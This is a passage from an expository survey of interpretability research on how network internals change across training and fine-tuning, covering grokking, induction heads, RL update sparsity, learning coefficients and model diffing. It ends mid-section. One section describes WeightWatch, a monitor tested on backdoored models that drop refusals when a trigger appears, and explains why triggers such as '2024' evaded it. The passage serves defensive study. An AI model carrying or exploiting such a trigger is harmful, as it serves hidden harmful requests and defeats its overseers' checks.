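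Symmetries alone can produce a barrier, so a barrier does not by itself show that two networks use different mechanisms. The weights (3, 2.25), halfway between (2, 3) and (4, 1.5), give an output of 6.75 for x = 1, while both ends give 6. The barrier is larger for the swapped six-weight network. At the midpoint, both hidden units have incoming weights of 0 and 0.75 and an outgoing weight of 0.5, so the output is 1.5 instead of 3 for (1, 2), and 0.75 instead of 5 for (2, 1). In 2022, Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues reordered the units of independently trained image classifiers to match each other as closely as possible, which removed the barrier for sufficiently wide networks.

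The absence of a barrier doesn't prove that the mechanisms are the same either. The two absolute-value networks have different mechanisms, yet every network on the line between them computes the absolute value perfectly. Whether there is a barrier also depends on the data used to measure the loss. If two cues always agree in the test data, there may be no barrier between a model that uses only the first cue and a model that uses only the second, but the models will disagree on data where the cues disagree.

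Barriers can still be informative when the networks share a starting point. Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned many copies of BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Copies with similar scores on ordinary test sentences fell into groups, with low barriers within a group and higher ones between groups. On specially written sentences, one group relied mostly on overlapping words, while the other made more use of syntax. The barriers suggested that the groups differed, but the researchers needed the special sentences to find out how.

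### Circuits that outlast their components

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) also followed particular circuits through 300 billion tokens of training. It searched for them in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models with 154 saved checkpoints each.

One of their four tasks was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". At each checkpoint, the researchers scored the connections between attention heads and MLP layers by their estimated effect on the answer, then kept the smallest set that achieved at least 80% of the model's performance. To test a set, they replaced the activations on all connections outside it with those from a similar sentence with a different answer.

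Many of the heads involved appeared at about the time the model learned the task. Some later weakened or stopped performing their function, but performance didn't fall because other heads took over. The overall algorithm stayed the same, with "name-mover" heads attending to the correct name and copying it. After a circuit formed, its membership tended to settle, especially in larger models, but could still shift considerably late in training. Its size also fluctuated, even while the algorithm stayed the same.

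This result gives some reason to expect that a description will survive further training, but the tasks were simple enough for small models, and the study did not cover fine-tuning. Calling the algorithm "the same" is also a judgement about roles such as name-moving, and a finer description of those roles might have revealed changes.

A component can also stay in place while its job changes. In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads, which continue repeated text, with function-vector heads in 12 language models. A function-vector head carries a compact signal for the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. Many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training. Removing function-vector heads hurt learning from examples more than removing induction heads did, particularly in larger models.

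An examiner who labelled such a head "induction" at an early checkpoint and reused the label later would therefore be wrong about a head that mattered. In the Pythia case, an examiner might make the opposite mistake, seeing a name-mover head fade and concluding that the model had lost the mechanism. Comparing lists of heads would not reveal either mistake.

### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

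Reinforcement learning seems to change far fewer of a model's parameters than supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate supplied answers. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after each kind of training. Reinforcement learning had altered only about 5% to 30% of the parameters, while supervised fine-tuning had altered 85% to 94%. The weights altered by reinforcement learning were spread over nearly all layers and matrices.

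When the researchers repeated two of the training runs and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got nearly the same models, with all parameters agreeing to within 0.0001 and slightly higher average test scores. Runs from the same starting model also tended to change the same weights. With two different random seeds, about 60% of the weights changed in one run were also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

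The changes were sparse, but their rank was more than 99% of the maximum possible. A matrix's rank is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. A sparse change can still have high rank. For example, altering only the diagonal of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix affects 0.1% of its entries but can produce a change of rank 1,000, while adding the same number to every entry produces a change of rank one.

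But rank counts a strong piece and a negligible one equally. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also reports the stable rank, which divides the summed squares of all the singular values by the square of the largest. It was only about 16 for a typical matrix in one model trained by reinforcement learning. The paper mainly studies on-policy distillation, where a teacher model grades every token that the student writes. In one model trained this way, keeping only the strongest 1% of the pieces, rescaled to the size of the full change, preserved the whole gain in reasoning. The changes are therefore nearly full-rank, but less evenly spread than that term suggests.

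#### Rounding

Mukherjee and colleagues compared weights stored in bfloat16, a coarse 16-bit format. Near a weight w, the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers is about |w|/128, so an update smaller than about |w|/256 disappears when the weight is rounded. For a weight of 0.02, the update must exceed about 0.00006. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, Adam moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step, so the stored value would change only after about 20 steps in the same direction.

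In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured weight updates in five models with up to 7 billion parameters. At each step, about 99% of the parameters had nonzero gradients, but about 99% of the 16-bit weights did not change. The small updates still accumulated in the optimiser's 32-bit copy of the weights. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also reports that an update can change almost all the weights in the 32-bit copy but only about 1% of those in the 16-bit copy.

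The most direct way to test whether a coarse number format causes the sparsity is to train in a more precise one. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal repeated their reinforcement learning with 32-bit numbers. The models performed identically, but their parameter updates were no longer sparse.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, agree that rounding makes the sparsity visible, and they found that the sparsity largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. But they argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because updates that kept adding up in the 32-bit copy would eventually push a weight past the rounding threshold. They propose that reinforcement learning makes small changes, which the structure of the starting model steers towards particular weights.

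Zhu and colleagues also corrected the way unchanged weights were counted. Mukherjee and colleagues had counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001, but a weight near 0.0005 can move by two bfloat16 steps and still count as unchanged. Using a test that accounts for the weight's size, Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged in various models, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 19% unchanged.

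So the two kinds of training do differ, and limited numerical precision explains why so many of the changes register as exactly zero. Rounding can also erase changes in supervised fine-tuning, but those changes are usually larger. In one comparison by Yu and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning moved the weights by 0.83% of their norm, while reinforcement learning from the same starting model moved them by 0.07%. Sparse rewards are apparently not the cause of the unchanged weights, since on-policy distillation gives feedback on every token and still left 64% to 83% of the weights unchanged. Like reinforcement learning, it trains on text that the model itself wrote, which Mukherjee and colleagues had already proposed as the main reason for the sparsity.

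#### What the altered weights have in common

Later results make it harder to argue that a pretrained model contains a distinct subnetwork for reinforcement learning to adjust, as the original finding suggested. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counts a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of its matrix. By this standard, reinforcement learning changed no weights in either of two models. Across these studies, the reported share of changed weights ranges from none to all, depending on the model, the number format and the threshold.

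Zhu and colleagues also rotated some of the weight matrices before training, without changing the model's function. The overlap between the altered weights then disappeared. Which entries change therefore depends partly on how the model's function is written as numbers, and the same function written differently would have a different "subnetwork". Two models can also change the same entries in different ways. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the updates of two models trained by reinforcement learning were nearly orthogonal within each layer, meaning they pointed in unrelated directions.

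Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether the size of a parameter change predicts how much a model forgets of what it could do before. In a small image classifier, the total change in the weights explained 34% of the variation in forgetting, and two more refined measures of it explained 58%. Changes in the activations explained about as much. The KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on the new task predicted forgetting better than these internal measures, explaining 96% of the variation in the classifier and 71% in their language models. Calculating it requires only the models' output probabilities, not their weights.

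### Fine-tuning for smaller circuits

Researchers can also change the learned structure on purpose while trying to keep the behaviour fixed. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, fine-tuned eight models of up to 4 billion parameters so that a chosen behaviour would depend on fewer connections between components. His method repeats four steps:

1. Rank the remaining connections by their estimated effect on the behaviour.
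2. Cut the weakest, at first 30% of them. A cut connection carries an activation from a similar prompt with a different answer.
3. Train a small add-on to the weights until the output through the remaining connections matches the original model's output.
4. Keep the result if accuracy and a measure of general language ability stay within set limits. Otherwise, undo the cut and try a smaller one.

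For four behaviours in eight models, the resulting circuits were smaller in 30 of 32 cases than those the best standard search found in the unmodified models. The average difference was a factor of 8.1, and the largest was 316. When Senthil Kumar ran the same procedure without training the weights, the circuits were larger in 29 of the 32 cases, so most of the reduction came from changing the model rather than from a better search. The procedure made only the targeted behaviour easier to locate. In GPT-2, it reduced the circuit for the John-and-Mary task from 61 heads to 24.

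The fine-tuned circuits chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples. Ordinary testing therefore showed little change, even though the circuit sufficient for the task had become several times smaller. However, the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, rose by a median of 9% on articles the procedure hadn't used.

Nearly all the connections in the small circuits also belonged to the circuits found in the original models. Senthil Kumar points out that this overlap can't show that the computation is the same one in a more compact form, because the weights behind those connections have changed. Counting connections also ignores what happens inside each component and in the add-on, so some of the computation may have moved there instead of becoming simpler.

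In his comparisons, ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with no attempt to cut connections, also reduced the circuits to about half their size. The size of a circuit is therefore not a fixed property of a behaviour, and finding a smaller circuit after an update does not show that the model lost part of an ability.

### Classifying an observed change

An examiner comparing an old and a new version of a model can start with the least demanding checks and work up to the most demanding. Each check can go wrong in a different way.

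1. Rule out changes outside the network. Run both versions with the same instructions, tools, sampling settings and number format. Skipping this step can lead an examiner to blame training for something that a new system prompt did.

2. Compare the architectures, including pruning masks and add-on weights. An examiner may mistake a function-preserving split for a new ability. A mask is easy to miss because the matrices keep their shape.

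3. Compare the parameters in the format that the deployed model uses, and report the threshold. If every number and the architecture are identical, the learned structure is too, and the examiner can stop. Otherwise, the distance says little, as a long move may be a symmetry and a short one may reverse an output. Comparing the wrong copies misleads as well. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) describes a run in which the 16-bit copy that generated the answers barely moved for about 20 steps while the optimiser's 32-bit copy went on changing.

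4. Compare the outputs on the same inputs, using full probabilities where possible, because the top answer can stay the same while the probabilities shift. Agreement covers only the inputs that the examiner tried, so two models that rely on different cues can pass together.

5. Look for a change in the learned structure. Run the same circuit search on both versions, and repeat it on the old version alone to see how much the result varies by chance. Without that baseline, noise in the search can pass for reorganisation. Then use the old description to predict what an intervention will do in the new version. A correct prediction supports the old description, though a vague one, such as "this head moves names", may survive a real change.

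6. Test whether the structural change caused the behavioural one, by putting the old version of a component back into the new model. If the old behaviour returns, the component probably contributed to the change. If the model breaks instead, the likeliest reason is that the other components have adapted to the new version, and the examiner has learned little about the cause.

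## Following structures as they form during training

Comparing two versions of a model can show that a component changed, but not when it changed or what else was changing at the time. A series of checkpoints shows the order of these changes, and it can also correct a wrong impression of the finished model. For example, some neurons in image classifiers fire for only one class of object, and researchers once hoped that these neurons would make the networks easy to interpret. Biderman and colleagues recount that others later found that such neurons harm performance and are left over from early training. Someone who studied only the finished classifier could see the neurons but would have no reason to suspect this.

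Other structures disappear before training ends. Barez and colleagues describe small models, trained on artificial sequences, that learned to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. As training continued and the loss kept falling, the models stopped doing this and relied on information stored in their weights. An examiner with only the last checkpoint would probably conclude that the models never had the ability.

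### Grokking

Sometimes a network gets every training example right early on, fails on new examples for a long time, and then learns to answer those too within a short stretch of training. Researchers call this grokking. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in small transformers trained on algorithmic puzzles.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the long delay between a network fitting its training data and succeeding on new data. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to zero at 113, so 100 + 30 gives 17. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. It soon got all of these pairs right, but its accuracy on the other 70% stayed low until around epoch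 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

The finished network adds numbers by adding angles:

1. The embedding turns each number a into the sine and cosine of the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the sine and cosine of w·(a + b), using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x·cos y − sin x·sin y.
3. The output matrices give each candidate answer c the score cos(w·(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

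With k = 1, each increase of 1 adds about 3.19 degrees. The number 100 becomes 318.6 degrees and 30 becomes 95.6 degrees. The two angles add up to 414.2 degrees, which is the same direction as 54.2 degrees, the angle for 17.

A single frequency separates neighbouring answers poorly, since at k = 1 the wrong answer 18 would score 0.998. The network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added their scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer gets 5 and the answer next to it gets about −2.

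The evidence for this account is unusually good. A sum of the five cosine waves explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the parts that the explanation leaves out were slightly worsening the network's performance.

#### Measuring the circuit before it shows

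Knowing the algorithm, the researchers could go back to earlier checkpoints and measure how much of it was already there. They wanted progress measures, quantities that change smoothly and start to move before the behaviour does. They defined two:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output scores. It is low if the angle-adding circuit works without help.
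- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the researchers remove those five frequencies and keep the rest. It is low if the network can answer from memory.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

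So the circuit grew for about 8,000 epochs while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The rise in excluded loss shows that the network increasingly depended on the key frequencies, even for pairs it had already memorised.

Weight decay, a rule that pulls every weight towards zero at each step, probably drives this. With the researchers' settings, a weight loses 0.1% of its size per step, so one that the gradient no longer supported would shrink to about 37% of its size in 1,000 steps. Memorising and adding angles both fit the training pairs, but the angle-adding circuit uses smaller weights. The networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation, and they generalised without delay when they had enough training data.

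Accuracy can jump even though the parts change gradually. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on an unseen pair the circuit gives the right answer 4 points and the memorising components give a wrong answer 6, so the network gets the pair wrong. When the circuit's contribution grows to 5 and that of the memorising components shrinks to 4, the network gets the pair right. If this happens to most pairs at about the same time, accuracy jumps. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many reported jumps in ability come from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring. It can't fully explain the jump here, because the test loss, which is a continuous measure, also dropped suddenly.

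According to Barez and colleagues, the account of memorisation and generalisation as competitors also predicted "ungrokking" before researchers observed it. In ungrokking, a network that has learned the general solution goes back to memorising if training continues on too little data.

#### Other tasks and other circuits

The two measures work only for networks that add in this way. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that Fourier analysis, which splits a signal into frequencies, suits modular addition in particular. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that one measure, based on how few frequencies dominate, tracks grokking well for addition. A measure based on whether the weights are biased towards sines or cosines worked better for multiplication.

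Networks can learn different circuits even for modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that changing the training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms, and that simple one-layer networks without attention use many more frequencies than transformers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses a "lottery ticket mechanism" to explain how particular frequencies emerge from random starting weights.

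### Induction heads

Language models learn thousands of things at once, which makes it harder to isolate how any one circuit forms. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) isolated the formation of induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated text, by studying 34 transformers over the course of training (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*).

They measured the ability with an in-context learning score, which is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. If a model's loss is 3.2 on the 50th token and 2.8 on the 500th, the score is −0.4. A more negative score means the model gains more from the extra text. The subtraction removes most of the effect of the model's overall performance.

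To find induction heads, the researchers used repeated random tokens. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the earlier copy of the next token and made the model more likely to predict that token.

The heads formed in a narrow window between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The in-context learning score improved sharply in the same window. The total loss curve showed only a small bump, which an engineer could easily take for noise. Single-layer models, which cannot form the usual two-layer circuit, did not undergo this change.

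Two changes in the same window of training may have a common cause or be unrelated. Removing the induction heads from fully trained small models greatly reduced their in-context learning. This shows that in-context learning in those models depends on the heads, but not that it arose because the heads formed. To test that, the researchers changed the architecture so that induction heads could form at a different time.

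In the text "A B … A", an induction head finds B by looking for a token that comes after an A. This normally takes two layers, because a head in an earlier layer must first copy information about each token into the next one. The researchers instead mixed each token's attention key with the key of the preceding token. With this "smeared key", B's key already includes information about A, so one layer is enough. One-layer models then developed the in-context learning they otherwise lack, and in deeper models the change came earlier in training.

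This is much stronger evidence than a coincidence in time, but it is not conclusive, because a smeared key makes the preceding token available to every head, and some mechanism other than induction might benefit from it. Olsson and colleagues rated their causal evidence as strong for small attention-only models and described their evidence for large models as correlational.

The sharp change can also occur without any one head switching on suddenly. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied how these heads form and how much they vary. As Barez and colleagues summarise the result, many heads in such controlled settings gradually learn induction, and their combined effect produces the abrupt change. An examiner looking for a single component responsible for a jump may therefore correctly find only slow change in every component.

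In 2024, Angelica Chen and colleagues also interfered with a structure while it was forming, in models that learn by filling in missing words. Attention heads began to track grammatical relations before the models improved on a grammar test, and suppressing this attention pattern delayed the improvement.

### The local learning coefficient

In these studies, researchers knew which structure they were looking for. With the local learning coefficient (LLC), they might be able to detect a change inside a network without knowing what to look for. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted the LLC from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same function.

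Take a network whose parameters w* are at a local minimum of the loss L. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. As ε gets smaller this volume shrinks, and in the simplest case

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the LLC. Two losses with a single weight and a minimum at zero show how it behaves:

- For L = w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). This interval has length 2·ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2.
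- For L = w⁴, the interval has length 2·ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4.

If the tolerance drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, the interval for w² shrinks tenfold, from 0.2 to 0.02, while the interval for w⁴ shrinks only from about 0.63 to 0.2. The flatter minimum, w⁴, keeps more good settings, and a network there has a lower LLC.

When the loss rises quadratically in every direction, λ is half the number of parameters. It is lower for neural networks because of symmetries like those in the previous section. For example, the network b·ReLU(a·x) computes 6x for positive x whenever a and b are positive and their product is 6. With the loss (a·b − 6)², the settings with loss below ε form a thin strip along a curve. As ε shrinks, only the strip's width shrinks, in proportion to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2, as if the network had one parameter instead of two. A smooth, reversible reparameterization doesn't change λ, but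 it can change the distance between two checkpoints.

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues start from the trained weights, take many small training steps with added noise and a pull back towards the start, and record the loss along the way. With n training examples, their estimate is

λ ≈ (n / log n) × (average loss nearby − loss at the start)

For 10,000 examples and an average loss that is 0.05 higher nearby, this gives about 54.

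*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) compared estimates of the coefficient with exact values in deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps and for which the exact values are known from theory. The estimates agreed with the exact values in networks of up to 100 million parameters. There is no comparable check for transformers.

In an image classifier, Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to a lower LLC and better test accuracy. Most of these runs ended with a training loss near zero, so the LLC could distinguish networks with almost the same training loss.

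In transformers, the trend in the estimated LLC changes at about the times when known structures form. Barez and colleagues call this the central result of developmental interpretability, the study of how networks acquire their structure. They also describe how George Wang and colleagues applied a version of the LLC to each attention head of a two-layer transformer. Heads of the same type had similar LLC curves during training, so the researchers could group them without first deciding what types existed. This helped them find a previously undescribed circuit that handles common sequences of tokens even when other tokens come in between. Heads that memorised more of these sequences tended to have higher LLCs than heads that follow a simple rule, such as matching brackets.

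That is a discovery made with a general-purpose measure, but in a toy model, and the measure takes a lot of compute. Each noisy step takes about as much as a training step. If an estimate took 2,000 steps, estimates at 100 checkpoints would take 200,000, more than the 143,000 steps in a complete Pythia run. Estimating each head separately would multiply that. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) says that such estimators need many epochs to converge. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that the estimates were numerically stable only after the sampling settings were tuned.

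### Features with a history

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) show finer detail than a single number for each head, but feature 500 in a dictionary trained on one checkpoint does not correspond to feature 500 in a dictionary trained on the next. Some researchers avoid this problem by starting each SAE from the weights of the previous one, or by training one shared dictionary on several checkpoints. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained independent SAEs and matched the features afterwards. They used seven checkpoints of two Pythia models (160 million and 410 million parameters) and four layers of each.

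They first recorded how strongly every feature fired at the same 20,000 token positions. For two successive checkpoints, they computed the correlation between each feature in the earlier checkpoint and each feature in the later one. They chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation and rejected any pair whose correlation was below 0.5.

Matching features to maximise total correlation can find good matches that taking the best pair first would miss. Suppose old feature A correlates 0.9 with new feature X and 0.8 with Y, while old feature B correlates 0.8 with X and 0.1 with Y. Taking the best pair first would match A to X and leave B with Y. That pair is too weak to accept, so B would seem to have disappeared and Y to be new. Matching A to Y and B to X gives a higher total and two good matches.

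Most features came and went early. The rate at which new ones appeared fell about fortyfold within the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps. The researchers focused on about 50 features in each model, called carriers, whose matches held in at least four of the six checkpoints after the start. At step 1,000, the carriers already responded to nearly the same things as they did at the end of training. But the direction each carrier writes when it fires, which is how it affects the model's predictions, was still nearly unrelated to its final direction and took most of the run to settle.

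To measure how much the late changes matter, the researchers replaced the carriers' directions in the final SAEs with those from step 1,000 and changed nothing else. The smaller model's loss rose by 0.96, about as much as when they removed the carriers (0.90). Someone who knew what a feature responded to at step 1,000 could therefore have inferred little about its later effect on predictions.

But part of the contrast comes from the method, because the researchers selected carriers for stable firing rather than stable directions. The whole activation space may also rotate during training, which would make an old direction wrong in the final model even if the feature's role had not changed. About a third of the carriers already fired weakly at step 0, when the weights were random, so some of what looks like early learning may come from the text.

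Removing the carriers did more damage than removing a similar number of other broad features. The difference was clear in the larger model (0.52 against 0.14), but in the smaller one (0.90 against 0.57) the margins of error overlapped.

### Early warning

If a structure forms before the behaviour it supports, inspecting it could reveal a coming ability that no test detects yet. The most striking example is the grokking network's 8,000 epochs of hidden growth. However, an engineer could not have used the restricted loss to see that growth during the run, because calculating this loss requires the five key frequencies, which the researchers took from the finished network.

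Nanda and colleagues also tried measures that don't require knowing the five frequencies. One was how concentrated the weights are on any few frequencies, which rose sharply only during cleanup, when the test loss was already dropping. Another was the total size of the weights, which fell throughout circuit formation. That fall would have given an early signal, but an engineer couldn't tell from it what the network was about to learn. The researchers wrote that they had no general way to predict when the change would come.

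Induction heads are a better case in one respect, because researchers now know the pattern in advance and can look for it in any new run. But the heads appear in the same window of training as in-context learning, so they give little warning, and developers already expect that ability. A test for induction heads would not help detect a dangerous capability whose circuit nobody has described.

The other signals in this section were also found only in hindsight. Barez and colleagues write that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it occurred. Stecher and colleagues used firing patterns at step 1,000 to predict which features would become carriers, with an AUC of 0.80 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger. But they fitted the predictor to some of a model's features and tested it on others from the same run, so they already had the outcomes. The most predictive measures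 included how widely a feature fires, and common features may simply be easier for successive SAEs to find again.

A developer would also need to know how much training runs differ. Barez and colleagues cite a study which found that abilities usually emerge at similar stages in runs with different random seeds, but that a few runs differ greatly from the rest. A warning level set from one run could fail in one of those outlying runs.

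A method that hardly uses internals has come closer to forecasting. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task and found that the ability then appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would. By measuring how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, they could predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Like most internal measures, the method requires someone to name the task beforehand, but it can be used without understanding the circuit.

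### What repeated probing can identify

*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026) shows that training the same kind of probe at every checkpoint and tracking its accuracy can be misleading. Lam-Muir trained models with 30 million parameters on an invented world of entities and relations. Three-hop questions about this world follow three relations in turn, as in "the teacher of the sister of the neighbour of" someone, and have 40 possible answers.

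A model given the questions as symbols mastered three-hop questions in 70 epochs, while one given English-like sentences needed 13,055. The second model then mastered four-hop questions in eight epochs, although it had never got more than three of 40 four-hop test questions right while learning three-hop ones. It might have been building something during that time that it later reused, but test scores alone cannot show whether it was.

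Lam-Muir trained probes on questions that the models could not yet answer and found that a little information about the answer was already present. With sentences, the probe picked the correct answer 5.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for blind guessing and 4.8% for guessing according to how common each answer was. With symbols, the probe reached 10.2%, compared with 4.6% for an untrained model.

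Lam-Muir could not tell whether the model's information about answers it could not yet give grew during training, because a question left the sample as soon as the model learned to answer it. Suppose a probe reads the answer to 50 easy questions 20% of the time and to 50 hard ones 4% of the time, for an average of 12%. When the model learns the easy questions, they drop out and the average falls to 4%. This would look like the model losing information just as it learned to use it. Lam-Muir looked for a fixed set of questions that covered every answer at least twice and stayed in the sample, but none lasted two successive checkpoints, so he chose not to report a curve.

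The flaw comes from this design, not from repeated probing itself. Keeping every question in the sample would avoid it, but the probe would then partly be reading answers the model already gives. Even a sound curve could not show that the model uses the information, so Lam-Muir concludes that the next step is to change the internal states and see whether the computation changes as predicted.

Biderman and colleagues had already proposed going further and changing the training. They argue that explaining why a finished model gave a certain output is useful, but that a science of AI has to explain why the model developed that behaviour. They suggest judging progress by three increasingly difficult abilities: predicting a property before a run ends, redirecting a run that is going wrong, and designing a procedure that reliably produces the properties people want. The experiments with the smeared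 key and the suppressed grammar heads are early examples of this approach, since each altered the formation of a structure and checked whether the corresponding ability changed too.

Pythia tested the prediction that models memorise text from late in training more readily than text from earlier. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later work with better methods confirmed the prediction. Predicting which passages a large model will memorise, without training it in full, remains an open problem.

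## Finding what further training changed

Developers usually turn a general language model into a product by training it further, for instance on sample conversations. Many behaviours people worry about, such as flattering users, seem to come from this stage. Model diffing compares the internals of two models, usually the versions before and after this further training, and tries to explain only the difference. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) expect this to be easier than explaining a whole model, because the further training takes far less compute than the original training and probably changes the model less.

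In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compare model diffing to version control, which lets programmers review the lines that changed instead of rereading the whole program. The comparison makes model diffing sound somewhat easier than it is, because an edit to a program leaves most lines unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning can move nearly every weight a little.

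### Weight differences

Subtracting the old weights from the new ones needs no input data. Suppose that fine-tuning adds this to a two-by-two weight matrix:

ΔW = [[0.4, 0.2], [0.8, 0.4]]

The second row is twice the first, so the matrix has rank one. It is the column (1, 2) multiplied by the row (0.4, 0.2), and for an activation (a₁, a₂) it gives

ΔW·a = (0.4·a₁ + 0.2·a₂) × (1, 2)

The update therefore computes one number from the activation and adds that multiple of (1, 2) to the layer's output. For the activation (2, 1), the number is 1, so the output shifts by (1, 2). For (1, −2), the number is 0, so the output is the same as before fine-tuning. An examiner can work this out from the four numbers without seeing the training data.

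A real update is a sum of many such pieces, which singular value decomposition sorts by strength. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, take the 20 strongest from each of two matrices in every layer and monitor the direction each one writes. Their method, WeightWatch, computes the cosine similarity between each direction and the model's activations, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if perpendicular. It records the lowest and highest values during ordinary conversations and flags any input with a value outside this range. The activation (3, 1) has a similarity of about 0.71 with (1, 2), so WeightWatch would flag it if the highest value recorded in ordinary conversations were 0.4.

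After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next one has about a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions to watch, so about 256,000 conversations would guarantee a rate of 1% or less, if later conversations resemble the earlier ones.

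Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on nine kinds of backdoored model, which refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. On eight of them, including models poisoned during reinforcement learning, it flagged at least 93% of the triggered answers, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. On the ninth, it flagged only two thirds of the triggered answers. That model's trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were probably common in the ordinary conversations, so the recorded range already covered them. Detection was much better with other trigger words.

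This weakness matters for anyone using the method on a model from a stranger. WeightWatch can flag a backdoor the first time somebody uses it, but it can't reveal the trigger beforehand. To audit a model, Zhong and Raghunathan look at the conversations that produce the most extreme values, and they will miss a backdoor if none of the conversations contains its trigger.

Zhong and Raghunathan applied this audit to three ordinary chat models and had another model label each direction. For Qwen 2.5, 2.3% of the labels mentioned emoji, compared with at most 0.2% for OLMo and Llama. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in half its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The labels can miss topics that were in the training data, however. Political content made up 2% to 4% of the OLMo training examples they sampled, but none of OLMo's labels mentioned politics. They suggest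 that data can be present without changing behaviour much.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder compares features instead of weights. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in 2024 as an extension of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). To compare a base model with its chat version, a crosscoder works as follows:

1. Both models read the same text, and the researchers record a pair of activations for each token, one from each model.
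2. An encoder turns the pair into a single list of feature strengths, most of them zero.
3. Each feature has two directions, one for the base model and one for the chat model. Two separate decoders multiply the shared strengths by these directions to rebuild the two activations.
4. Training reduces both reconstruction errors while keeping the number or the strength of active features low.
5. The researchers compare the lengths of each feature's two directions.

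If a feature's base direction has a length near zero, the crosscoder doesn't need that feature to rebuild the base model's activations. Minder and colleagues score this as

score = ½ × (1 + (chat length − base length) / the larger length)

A feature with a length of 2 in both models scores 0.5 and counts as shared. If its length is 2 in the chat model but 0.1 in the base model, it scores 0.975. Features scoring above 0.9 count as "chat-only", but a high score does not by itself show that chat training created the concept.

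#### False new features

That conclusion is often wrong. The training loss for early crosscoders included a penalty equal to a feature's strength times the sum of its two lengths. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this penalty can make an old concept look new.

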